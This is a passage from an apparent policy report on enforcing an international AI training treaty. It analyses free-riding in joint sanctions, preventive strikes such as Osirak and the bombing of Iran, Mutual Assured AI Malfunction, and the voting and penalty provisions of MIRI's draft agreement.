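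Only A punishes until the states agree on a price, which is difficult. Each extra punisher is worth 8 to A, so A would pay B up to 8, while B would accept anything above 2. If all four partners held out for 8, A would pay 32 and keep only the 2 it gains by acting alone. B also has a reason to claim that it cares as little about the violator as D does, because D would need a payment of 4.

Holding out is a bigger problem when the punishment needs every member. D would gain by joining even without payment, but A has far more to lose if the effort fails, so D can threaten to stay out unless A pays much more. A could reduce this danger by fixing one payment formula for all partners in advance, such as each state's cost minus its own benefit. The formula would have to use figures that A can check, such as lost exports, because governments can understate how much they care.

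Partners must also believe that they will be paid. If D thinks A will keep its promise with probability z, A has to promise 4/z. This is 5 units when z is 80 per cent, but when z is below 50 per cent it exceeds the 8 units that D's help is worth to A, and the bargain fails. B and C need a promise of 2/z, so A can still recruit them until their confidence falls below 25 per cent, which means the small states again drop out first.

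Paying everything in advance only moves the risk to A, because D could take the money and resume trading. The Bush administration forgave large debts to win and keep support for the sanctions on Iraq, and a creditor that has forgiven a debt cannot easily demand it again. Monthly payments would limit what either side could lose. If the sanctions lasted a year, D would receive a third of a unit for each month in which customs figures showed that it had kept its market closed. A could deposit the full 12 units with a common body beforehand, so that a new government in A could not cancel the payments.

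This arrangement depends on a member as rich and as interested as A. If A were the violator and the other four kept their stakes, D would still need slightly more than 4 to punish, but its help would be worth only 4 to each of B and C. Neither would pay the whole amount, although the help would be worth 8 to them together. They would have to split the payment, and each would be better off if the other paid more.

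## Deciding what role to leave for one state's preventive strike

Finding and paying partners takes time, and a state that could destroy a forbidden AI project by itself may not want to wait. A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a weapons or AI programme before it poses an imminent threat. It needs only one frightened government with the means to carry it out, no matter how many others would rather leave the work to somebody else.

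In the invented example, suppose A would lose 15 units by striking and have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the violator. A's expected gain would be 0.6 × 40 − 15 = 9 units. The table compares this with the results of sanctions.

| Member | Only A imposes sanctions | All five impose sanctions | Only A strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 34 | 9 |
| B and C, each | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| D and E, each | 2 | 4 | 6 |
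| Group | 14 | 70 | 45 |

A would rather strike than impose sanctions alone, although it would do far better if all five imposed them. D and E do best when A strikes, because they bear none of the burden. They therefore have a reason to drag out talks on sanctions until A loses patience. The table leaves out deaths from the strike and any retaliation by the violator. If retaliation reduced A's payoff by more than 9 units, a strike would leave A worse off than doing nothing.

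The prospect of a strike also makes the other members less willing to punish. B's sanctions are normally worth 4 units to B. If A is expected to strike, they matter only in the 40 per cent of cases in which the strike fails, so they are worth 1.6. B and C would also have no reason to punish together, since each would spend 6 units and gain only 3.2. The deposits needed to prevent shirking rise too, from 4 units to 8.8 for B and C and from 8 to 10.4 for D and E.

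### What the raids on Iraq and Syria achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Iranian jets had attacked it the previous September and done little damage. Advocates of preventive force often credit the Israeli raid with keeping nuclear weapons from Saddam Hussein. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

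In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid, which was supposed to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite gross inefficiencies, Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. The raid therefore seems to have hastened Iraq's decision to seek a weapon, but whether it brought Iraq closer to a bomb depends on what Saddam would have ordered if Israel had left the reactor alone, which nobody can know.

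Israel's second raid, in September 2007, heavily damaged a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet begun operating. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more, and that few leaders condemned the attack. No replacement reactor is known. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the site. President Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or an announced justification. Israel had more at stake and acted alone, as Olson's condition would suggest.

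*The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes were set back for far longer than the technical damage alone would explain. That delay also reflects what happened after each attack, including, in Iraq's case, the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed it. The paper also warns that Israel's enemies have since made their facilities harder to attack, whereas Iraq and Syria had each relied on a single facility.

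States attacked nuclear facilities 16 times between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks seem to have delayed the programmes only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective, because many missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's programme was a much harder target than Iraq's or Syria's. It had several enrichment sites, some of them underground. Iran's nuclear chief says it built those underground because Israel and the United States might attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Both countries bombed Iran in June 2025, hitting Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan during a 12-day war.

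American intelligence had thought that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes it raised this estimate to between nine months and a year, according to Middle East Eye (2026), so the attack delayed a bomb by roughly half a year. A second and much larger war began on 28 February 2026. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that the estimate was unchanged after two months of that war. This is weak evidence of how well a second round of bombing works, because most of the new attacks were on conventional military targets.

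The strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. In November 2026 they still had no access to the bombed sites and could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA thinks this would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the first war, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

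The best evidence in favour of the strikes is that Iran does not seem to be rebuilding. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that it had seen no repair work at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025 (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). But this covers only the sites the agency can watch from outside, and a government that wanted a weapon would have good reason to avoid building it where its enemies had already bombed twice.

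Bombing has not yet produced a settlement either. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June 2026, which Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) describes as the start of talks on the nuclear programme and other disputes. By late July the United States had resumed its strikes, and US intelligence thought they were unlikely to soften Iran's position (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026)). Iran says it still keeps its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Grenada Chronicle's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026) reports that hardliners now talk about building a weapon.

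The damage to inspection is the most worrying result for a treaty designer. Both wars followed IAEA findings against Iran, and Iran accuses the attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. It now refuses access to the bombed sites until the war has permanently ended. Other states could still punish Iran. Three European governments used snapback to restore UN sanctions after the first war, and in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. But a coalition that does not know what Iran has cannot easily agree on how much pressure to apply or when to lift it.

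### Which programmes states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack if they thought the other government might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fuhrmann names a history of violent conflict and an authoritarian government as the main sources of that fear. The states without nuclear weapons whose facilities were attacked were all undemocratic, although several democracies had considered building a bomb or had built one.

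Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. But the United States decided against attacking Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and India dropped a plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. The general finding and these cases can both be true if the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deters governments that feel moderately threatened but has little effect on those that fear for their survival.

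Parties to an AI treaty cannot count on a strike against every violator. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear plants in the 1950s, and an American ally that broke a limit on AI training would probably be just as safe from attack. A nuclear-armed violator would be too dangerous for most states to attack. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only attack on the nuclear facilities of a state that already had the bomb came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed.

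### What the law on force allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take these words literally. Others also allow a state to act against an imminent attack, and they usually cite a formula from a dispute over the Caroline, a ship that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837. The formula requires a need for self-defence so urgent that it leaves no time for deliberation. On either reading a preventive strike is unlawful, because it comes before any attack is imminent.

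Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States delayed some deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel for about two months. All 15 members agreed that Israel had broken the Charter's ban on the use of force, but almost none of them was willing to make a sacrifice to punish it.

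The attacks that delayed nuclear programmes came well before any threat was imminent, when the law supports such attacks least. Some governments now argue that a threat can count as imminent if waiting would lose the last chance to stop it. This argument would appeal to a state watching a rival's forbidden training run, but it would also appeal to any state that feared its rival's next technology. The rule against force would then restrain very little.

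Training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, even if a treaty forbids it. Countermeasures may not involve force, so bombing a data centre cannot qualify as one. Writing a right to strike into the treaty would not make a strike lawful, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. Lawyers disagree about when a cyber operation amounts to force, but one that only interrupted a training run might be a lawful countermeasure against a state that had broken the treaty. The Security Council could authorise a strike if no permanent member vetoed it.

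### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of preventive attacks already restrains the leading AI powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. A state that built superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Since large data centres are hard to hide and harder to defend, a government tempted to race ahead should expect this and hold back.

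The possible responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want governments to tell one another about this escalation ladder, build large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They also mention a joint off-switch, which would resemble the chip licences that several treaty members renew together.

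MAIM avoids second-order free riding because it needs only one willing rival. A project will probably fail if any state able to disable it finds the risk unacceptable. States that are less worried or less capable can leave the job and its dangers to that rival. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt to AI development would hold, since they expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) presents MAIM as a possible route to enforceable agreements. States that fear sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections, which would make more detailed rules possible.

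### Whether rivals could see enough and act in time

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easier to track than improvements in algorithms, which may matter just as much. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had used far less computing power than American firms. A state could therefore miss a breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud-computing service for a bid for dominance and attack it. Spying to prevent such mistakes could make matters worse, because the same spies could steal the technology.

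Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for inspection. This is fair, but a strategy that relies on attack has to work with the evidence governments actually have. Iran's experience also suggests that a state threatened with bombing may shut inspectors out.

Weak evidence may not stop a frightened state from striking either. In the example, A gains 24 units on average if it strikes a real violator and loses 15 either way, so it expects to benefit from a strike if it is more than 62.5 per cent sure of the breach. This threshold is lower than the 75 per cent for sanctions because A ignores the harm a strike would do to an innocent state.

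The time available for a strike is just as uncertain. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that once AI systems take over AI research, the step to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years. Nobody has seen this happen, so a cautious government would have to plan for both possibilities, and the fear of acting too late would push it to strike early.

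It is also hard to know what should provoke a response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare AI development to slicing a salami, because a state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as one line that states should not cross. They also argue that vague lines can deter, as when American generals hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be. A treaty would help more than either suggestion, because a written limit on training gives every member the same line, and inspectors can report when a state has crossed it.

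### Whether the threat would be believed

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the victim might retaliate. The American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for the danger of nuclear war and think that a known ladder of responses, beginning with mild ones, reduces it. The ladder plausibly helps with the milder responses, but it helps less with attacks on data centres, where each side might expect the other to give way.

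A project could also survive the attack if its developers trained the model across many sites, put data centres underground or rebuilt what they lost. Hendrycks and colleagues say that building underground takes three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They are probably right that today's largest projects are exposed, but dispersal would quickly reduce A's chance of success. If A had to destroy two sites and had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed only 36 per cent of the time. Even if the cost stayed at 15, A would then lose 0.6 on average by striking.

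In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance that deterrence would work. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 per cent that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show how a strategy can look reasonable at every step and still be more likely to fail than to work.

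Some analysts would rather make such attacks less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. It could also protect a treaty violator from punishment.

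Critics at the RAND Corporation add that even a believable threat might not deter a state, because it loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might go ahead, but say that it would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions. In the example, the breach is worth 35 units to the violator, and a 60 per cent chance of losing the project reduces that to an expected 14. The violator would still go ahead if it faced only the threat of a strike. But the other members would now need to threaten a loss of only 14 units instead of 35, so a strike threat and joint penalties together can deter a breach that neither would deter alone.

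### When the threat helps and when it replaces sanctions

The effect on the other members depends on whether they expect A to strike without them. Suppose each punisher now adds 0.15 instead of 0.2 to the probability that sanctions succeed, so that all five together succeed 75 per cent of the time. If the sanctions fail, A may strike. The table shows what a member saves by shirking while the others punish.

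| Member | No strike is possible | A strikes whatever the others did | A strikes only if all five punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C, each | 3 | 4.8 | 0 |
| D and E, each | 4.5 | 5.4 | 3 |

If A will strike whether or not B and C do their share, shirking becomes more attractive to them. If A will strike only when everyone has done their share, a shirker also loses the protection of the strike, and B and C no longer gain by shirking.

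A gains 9 by striking even if B has shirked, so B has no reason to believe A's promise to hold back. The promise becomes believable if A needs the other members' support. Suppose retaliation would reduce A's gain by 10 units if A struck alone, but by only 5 if the others supported it. A would then lose 1 by striking alone and gain 4 by striking with their support. Allies can create the same dependence by refusing their bases and airspace to a state that attacks without their agreement.

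Members may also impose sanctions because they fear the strike. If the strike would harm B by more than the 12 units B expects to gain from it, the threat makes B's sanctions worth more to B than they would be without it. For D, the threshold is 6 units. Such harm is easy to imagine. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz six months into the war. But a member that fears the strike might try to restrain A instead of punishing the violator.

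In the 1990s, attacks on Iraq first supported a system of joint enforcement and later took its place. In January 1993, while the system was still working, the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspections, and the inspections went on. By December 1998 the system had broken down and the inspectors had left. American and British aircraft then bombed Iraq for four days, and the inspectors did not return for almost four years.

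An AI treaty that leaves room for protective actions as a last resort should therefore allow a strike only after inspectors have confirmed a breach and joint penalties have failed. Members should also keep their inspectors well away from military planning, since a state will not allow an inspection that it thinks will produce a list of targets. None of this would help much against the United States or China, because each could probably survive a strike on its data centres and retaliate with nuclear weapons. If either broke the treaty, the other members would have to rely mainly on joint penalties.

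## Testing draft AI agreements

Governments had signed several international statements on AI by November 2026, but none limited the training of frontier models or set a penalty for breaking such a limit. We therefore have to look at proposals to see how joint punishment might work under an AI treaty.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no cap on AI training. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects their national security, so it would probably not cover a secret state project. Members report to a conference and settle disputes by negotiation. A state that ignored the convention would face criticism but no set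 penalty.

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on AI that it could break. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", and Washington also announced a channel for AI incidents. Regular talks would let one government ask about a suspicious training run before accusing the other of wrongdoing.

In November 2026 France led a non-binding declaration that both governments and companies signed. According to Global News, its supporters include Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They plan early-warning systems for serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against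 the declaration's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The same month, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect the sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains behind AI, as The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reports. States that coordinate on supply chains could later agree to refuse chips to a violator, but for now they are protecting the industry rather than limiting it.

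Koh and Walton (2026) go further in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Rivalry hinders these efforts, because Washington fears that binding limits would weaken American firms while China advances, and Beijing has strategic reasons to resist rules that others have shaped (Mail & Guardian, *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, 2026).

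### Who could block a decision under MIRI's draft

The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It contains 15 articles with a commentary. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Members would move all but their smallest clusters of AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors would check how the owners used the chips.

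A technical body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Under Article III, the Council's members must agree on every proactive decision, and each can veto what the technical body decides. The table shows what happens when the two countries disagree.

| Question | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
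| May a medium-sized training run start? | It does not start |
| May a member receive new AI chips? | It does not receive them |
| May a member receive chipmaking equipment? | It does not receive it |
| Should a suspicious run pause? | It continues |
| Should inspectors visit a suspected site? | They stay away |
| Has a member broken the agreement? | The Council makes no finding |
| Should members impose sanctions? | The Council does not call for them |
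| Was a member's strike unjustified? | The Council makes no finding |

The veto helps enforcement where chip supplies are concerned. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members, but either Council member, acting alone, could veto the approval and cut off a violator's supply of new chips. This resembles the snapback rule for sanctions on Iran.

For most other steps, the veto protects the violator. If other members accused China, it could refuse the inspection, prevent a finding and stop the Council from calling for sanctions. The draft does not require an accused Council member to step aside. Such a rule would not work with only two Council members, because the accuser would be the only judge. The rule would need a Council of at least three, preferably with some members allied to neither power.

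Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council, but under consensus each new member adds a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a justified inspection. A Council of two would approve it 64 per cent of the time, a Council of five 33 per cent, and a Council of 15 less than 4 per cent.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is another version of the same proposal with different voting rules. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and can approve an inspection by simple majority. On the same assumptions, it would approve a justified inspection more than 99 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower, since governments tend to follow their allies. The United States and China may also refuse to join a body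 that can outvote them on inspections of their own data centres, and Scher and colleagues think no agreement would be viable without both countries.

The draft also sets no deadline for the Council to decide whether to call an inspection. An accused state has five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. According to the commentary, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach the training limit. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach it in little more than a day. A run 100 times over the limit would take them about four months, so inspectors could interrupt it if the Council acted promptly. The accused state must also approve the inspectors, and no member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, whereas the earlier example of 1,000 suspected cases required visits to about 58 sites.

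### Which punishments the draft requires

The draft permits far more punishment than it requires. Under Article I, each member "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures against dangerous AI development in non-member states, so D could comply by doing nothing. The article does not cover measures against another member. If A and B cut their trade with a member that had broken the training limit, D could take over that trade without breaking Article I.

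Article XI lets the Council order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware and "call for sanctions". The other members have no duty to impose the sanctions, but the call could still make a difference if Drezner is right that an organisation's support helps to hold a coalition together.

Article VI is the main exception. Members may sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only with authorisation from the technical body, which would normally refuse sales to non-members. A member that sells chips to an outsider without permission is therefore itself breaking the agreement, and the others could respond with countermeasures. This makes one important penalty compulsory, but the states that supply chips bear nearly all of its cost, and the draft has no provision for compensating them.

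Article XII of the draft covers "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. A member with credible evidence may act without asking the Council first, and the other members promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. This promise does not cover sanctions, which the draft treats as a separate, earlier step. A violator could therefore answer tariffs with its own tariffs without breaking Article XII, although it could not respond that way to a justified airstrike. Since retaliation can deter states from punishing a violator, those that impose sanctions need the same protection.

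Sanctions are also supposed to come before force, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A frightened government would probably consider any suspected superintelligence project time-sensitive. The Council reviews each strike afterwards, but a member that carried out the strike could block a finding against itself.

The draft ties inspection too closely to force. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, including where each member keeps its chips. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in chips at declared sites being easier to disable. A government that fears a strike would therefore have more reason to hide some of its chips.

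A state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice under Article XV, and must remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Other members may still take protective actions against it afterwards, so withdrawing does not protect it from them. But the technical body normally approves chip sales to members and refuses them to non-members, so unless a Council member uses its veto, a violator does better to stay in the agreement than to leave. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger barriers to leaving, such as kill switches that the United States and China would install in each other's chip clusters, or chip licences that several states must renew, but leave these out of the draft.

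### Whether fear would supply the motive

Scher and colleagues would reply that states need little compulsion. They say superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so members already have strong reasons to watch one another, and leaders who understood the danger would probably act to stop a rogue project.

Fear could solve the problem. If it made every member of the invented group care slightly more than three times as much about stopping the violator, even D and E would gain more than the 6 units they spend on punishing, so all five would punish without being asked. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for a similar exception when states feel extremely insecure.

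But the same fear makes a strike more attractive to A. With its stake tripled, A would expect to gain 57 units from a strike instead of 9. The prospect of that strike would again cut the value of the others' sanctions by 60 per cent. B's sanctions would then be worth 4.8 units to B, and D's 2.4 to D, but each would lose 6 by imposing them, so neither would. For sanctions to be worth imposing, B would have to care almost four times as much as it does in the original example, and D seven and a half times as much. A treaty that makes it easy to strike alone therefore weakens the motive for sanctions that its drafters rely on.

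Members may also fear superintelligence without fearing a particular training run. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. By their count, between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Suppose D would value preventing superintelligence at 1,000 units but thought a run had only a 1 per cent chance of producing it. Stopping that run would be worth 10 units to D, the same as its stake in the example, so D would leave the punishing to A. Article II requires members to presume that any unauthorised run above the limit aims at superintelligence, which settles a legal argument but doesn't change D's estimate of the danger.

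I think fear would most strongly motivate states to act against an open attempt to build superintelligence, the case Scher and colleagues care about most. It would motivate them less to act against the smaller breaches that come first, when penalties are easier to impose and the violator has less to lose by stopping. Their draft also assumes that governments will change their minds, since they say that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

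### Other proposals

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited. If they are right, members will find it harder to avoid punishing a breach by disputing the evidence. Where doubtful evidence had raised D's deposit to 16 units, reliable audits would bring it back towards 8 but no lower, because a state that is certain of the breach can still gain by leaving the punishment to others.

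Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would begin with middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the European Union. As PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan, AI companies could sell in these countries' combined markets only if they tested models before release and accepted independent audits. LaForge and Orr want the group to bring a common agenda to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

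This plan needs no permission from Washington or Beijing, and closing a market to one company's AI services may be a small enough burden that even D would take part without being asked. But a test before release comes after training, and a company or government could use a dangerous model internally without ever selling it. The plan therefore suits rules about products better than a cap on training.

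Chips for Peace, an older proposal in Lawfare, relies on the lead of the United States and its democratic allies in AI and its supply chains. These countries would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Allies would probably agree more easily than rivals to refuse chips to an outsider. But China would start as an outsider with its own chip industry, and the smaller allies could do little if the United States broke the agreement.

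### Four possible violators

The first case is a small member that imports all its chips. It sends the inspectors home and starts a forbidden run on 1,600 H100s, which cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and would reach the limit in about a week. Neither the United States nor China wants this, so the Council agrees quickly. The chipmakers lose only a minor customer, and nobody else has to do much. But the violator's existing chips keep working. Article VII allows remote shut-off devices, but if engineers have not yet built and installed them, members have to choose between slow sanctions and a strike. Punishment can also stall if the violator is a close ally of the United States or China, because its protector can prevent a finding. The other Council member could still stop new chips from reaching the violator.

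A violator that makes part of the chip supply chain can retaliate. Suppose South Korea breaks the limit and threatens to withhold memory chips. This raises each state's cost of punishing from 6 units to 9, which is enough to stop A from punishing alone. If A, B and C all punish, A gains 24 units and B and C gain 12 each, so all three gain more than their costs. But if C stays out, B would gain only 8, so B stays out too, and then so does A. The draft does not require any of the three to take part. Washington might also prefer to settle privately with South Korea, an ally, and could block the Council's finding while it tried.

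Taiwan would be a harder case, because China claims the island and would sit on the Council that judged it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without an arrangement like this, Article VI would normally stop members from selling chipmaking equipment to the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's AI chips.

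If the violator is the United States or China, the Council cannot act against it. The violator can veto inspections and findings, and can withhold its share of the technical body's budget, which only Council members fund. Let A be the other power. Suppose retaliation raises each state's cost of punishing to 13 units. Even if all five members punish, D and E each receive only 10 units of benefit, so they drop out. B and C would then receive only 12 each, so they drop out too, which leaves A with 8 units of benefit for a cost of 13. Nobody punishes, although the group would have a net gain of 35 units if all five did.

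A could still investigate with its own intelligence services and attack under Article XII without a vote, but it would risk nuclear war. In this case the draft offers little more than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction with better information. That is a serious weakness, because these two countries are the most able to build superintelligence.

Non-members face the draft's strictest rules. Every member must seek permission before selling them AI chips, and the technical body would normally refuse. Suppliers would bear the cost of the lost sales. In the earlier chokepoint example, the sole supplier, D, loses 2 units overall by refusing to sell, so a supplier in its position would be tempted to sell in secret. If the others had a 50 per cent chance of noticing, a penalty slightly above 4 units would deter it. But under the draft, the penalty would apply only if the Council agreed that the supplier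 had broken the rules and the members then chose to impose it.

The chip ban would work well against a non-member that had few chips and could not make its own, but poorly against one that already had large data centres. Members are encouraged, but not obliged, to help detect dangerous projects outside the agreement, and broader sanctions are voluntary. A non-member could rent computing power in member states under supervision, unless the members forbade it.

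### What the draft provides and leaves out

The table compares the draft with features that would make joint punishment more likely.

| Design feature | Failure it addresses | The draft's provision |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties that start unless members vote to stop them | The violator's friends block a vote | Either Council member can stop new chips and equipment, but the Council must agree to call for sanctions |
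| No vote for the accused | A violator protects itself | None |
| A duty to carry out some penalties | Members leave punishment to others | Members must obey limits on chip sales, but sanctions are voluntary |
| Deposits paid in advance | Shirkers lose nothing | None |
| Payments to suppliers that refuse to sell | The state that holds a chokepoint keeps selling | None |
| Protection from retaliation | The violator makes punishing too expensive | Covers protective actions but not sanctions |
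| Deadlines for every decision | The training run ends before members act | Five days for an explanation and 24 hours for access, but no deadline for the Council |
| Force only after joint penalties fail | Members wait for one state to strike | Force is a last resort, except in urgent cases |
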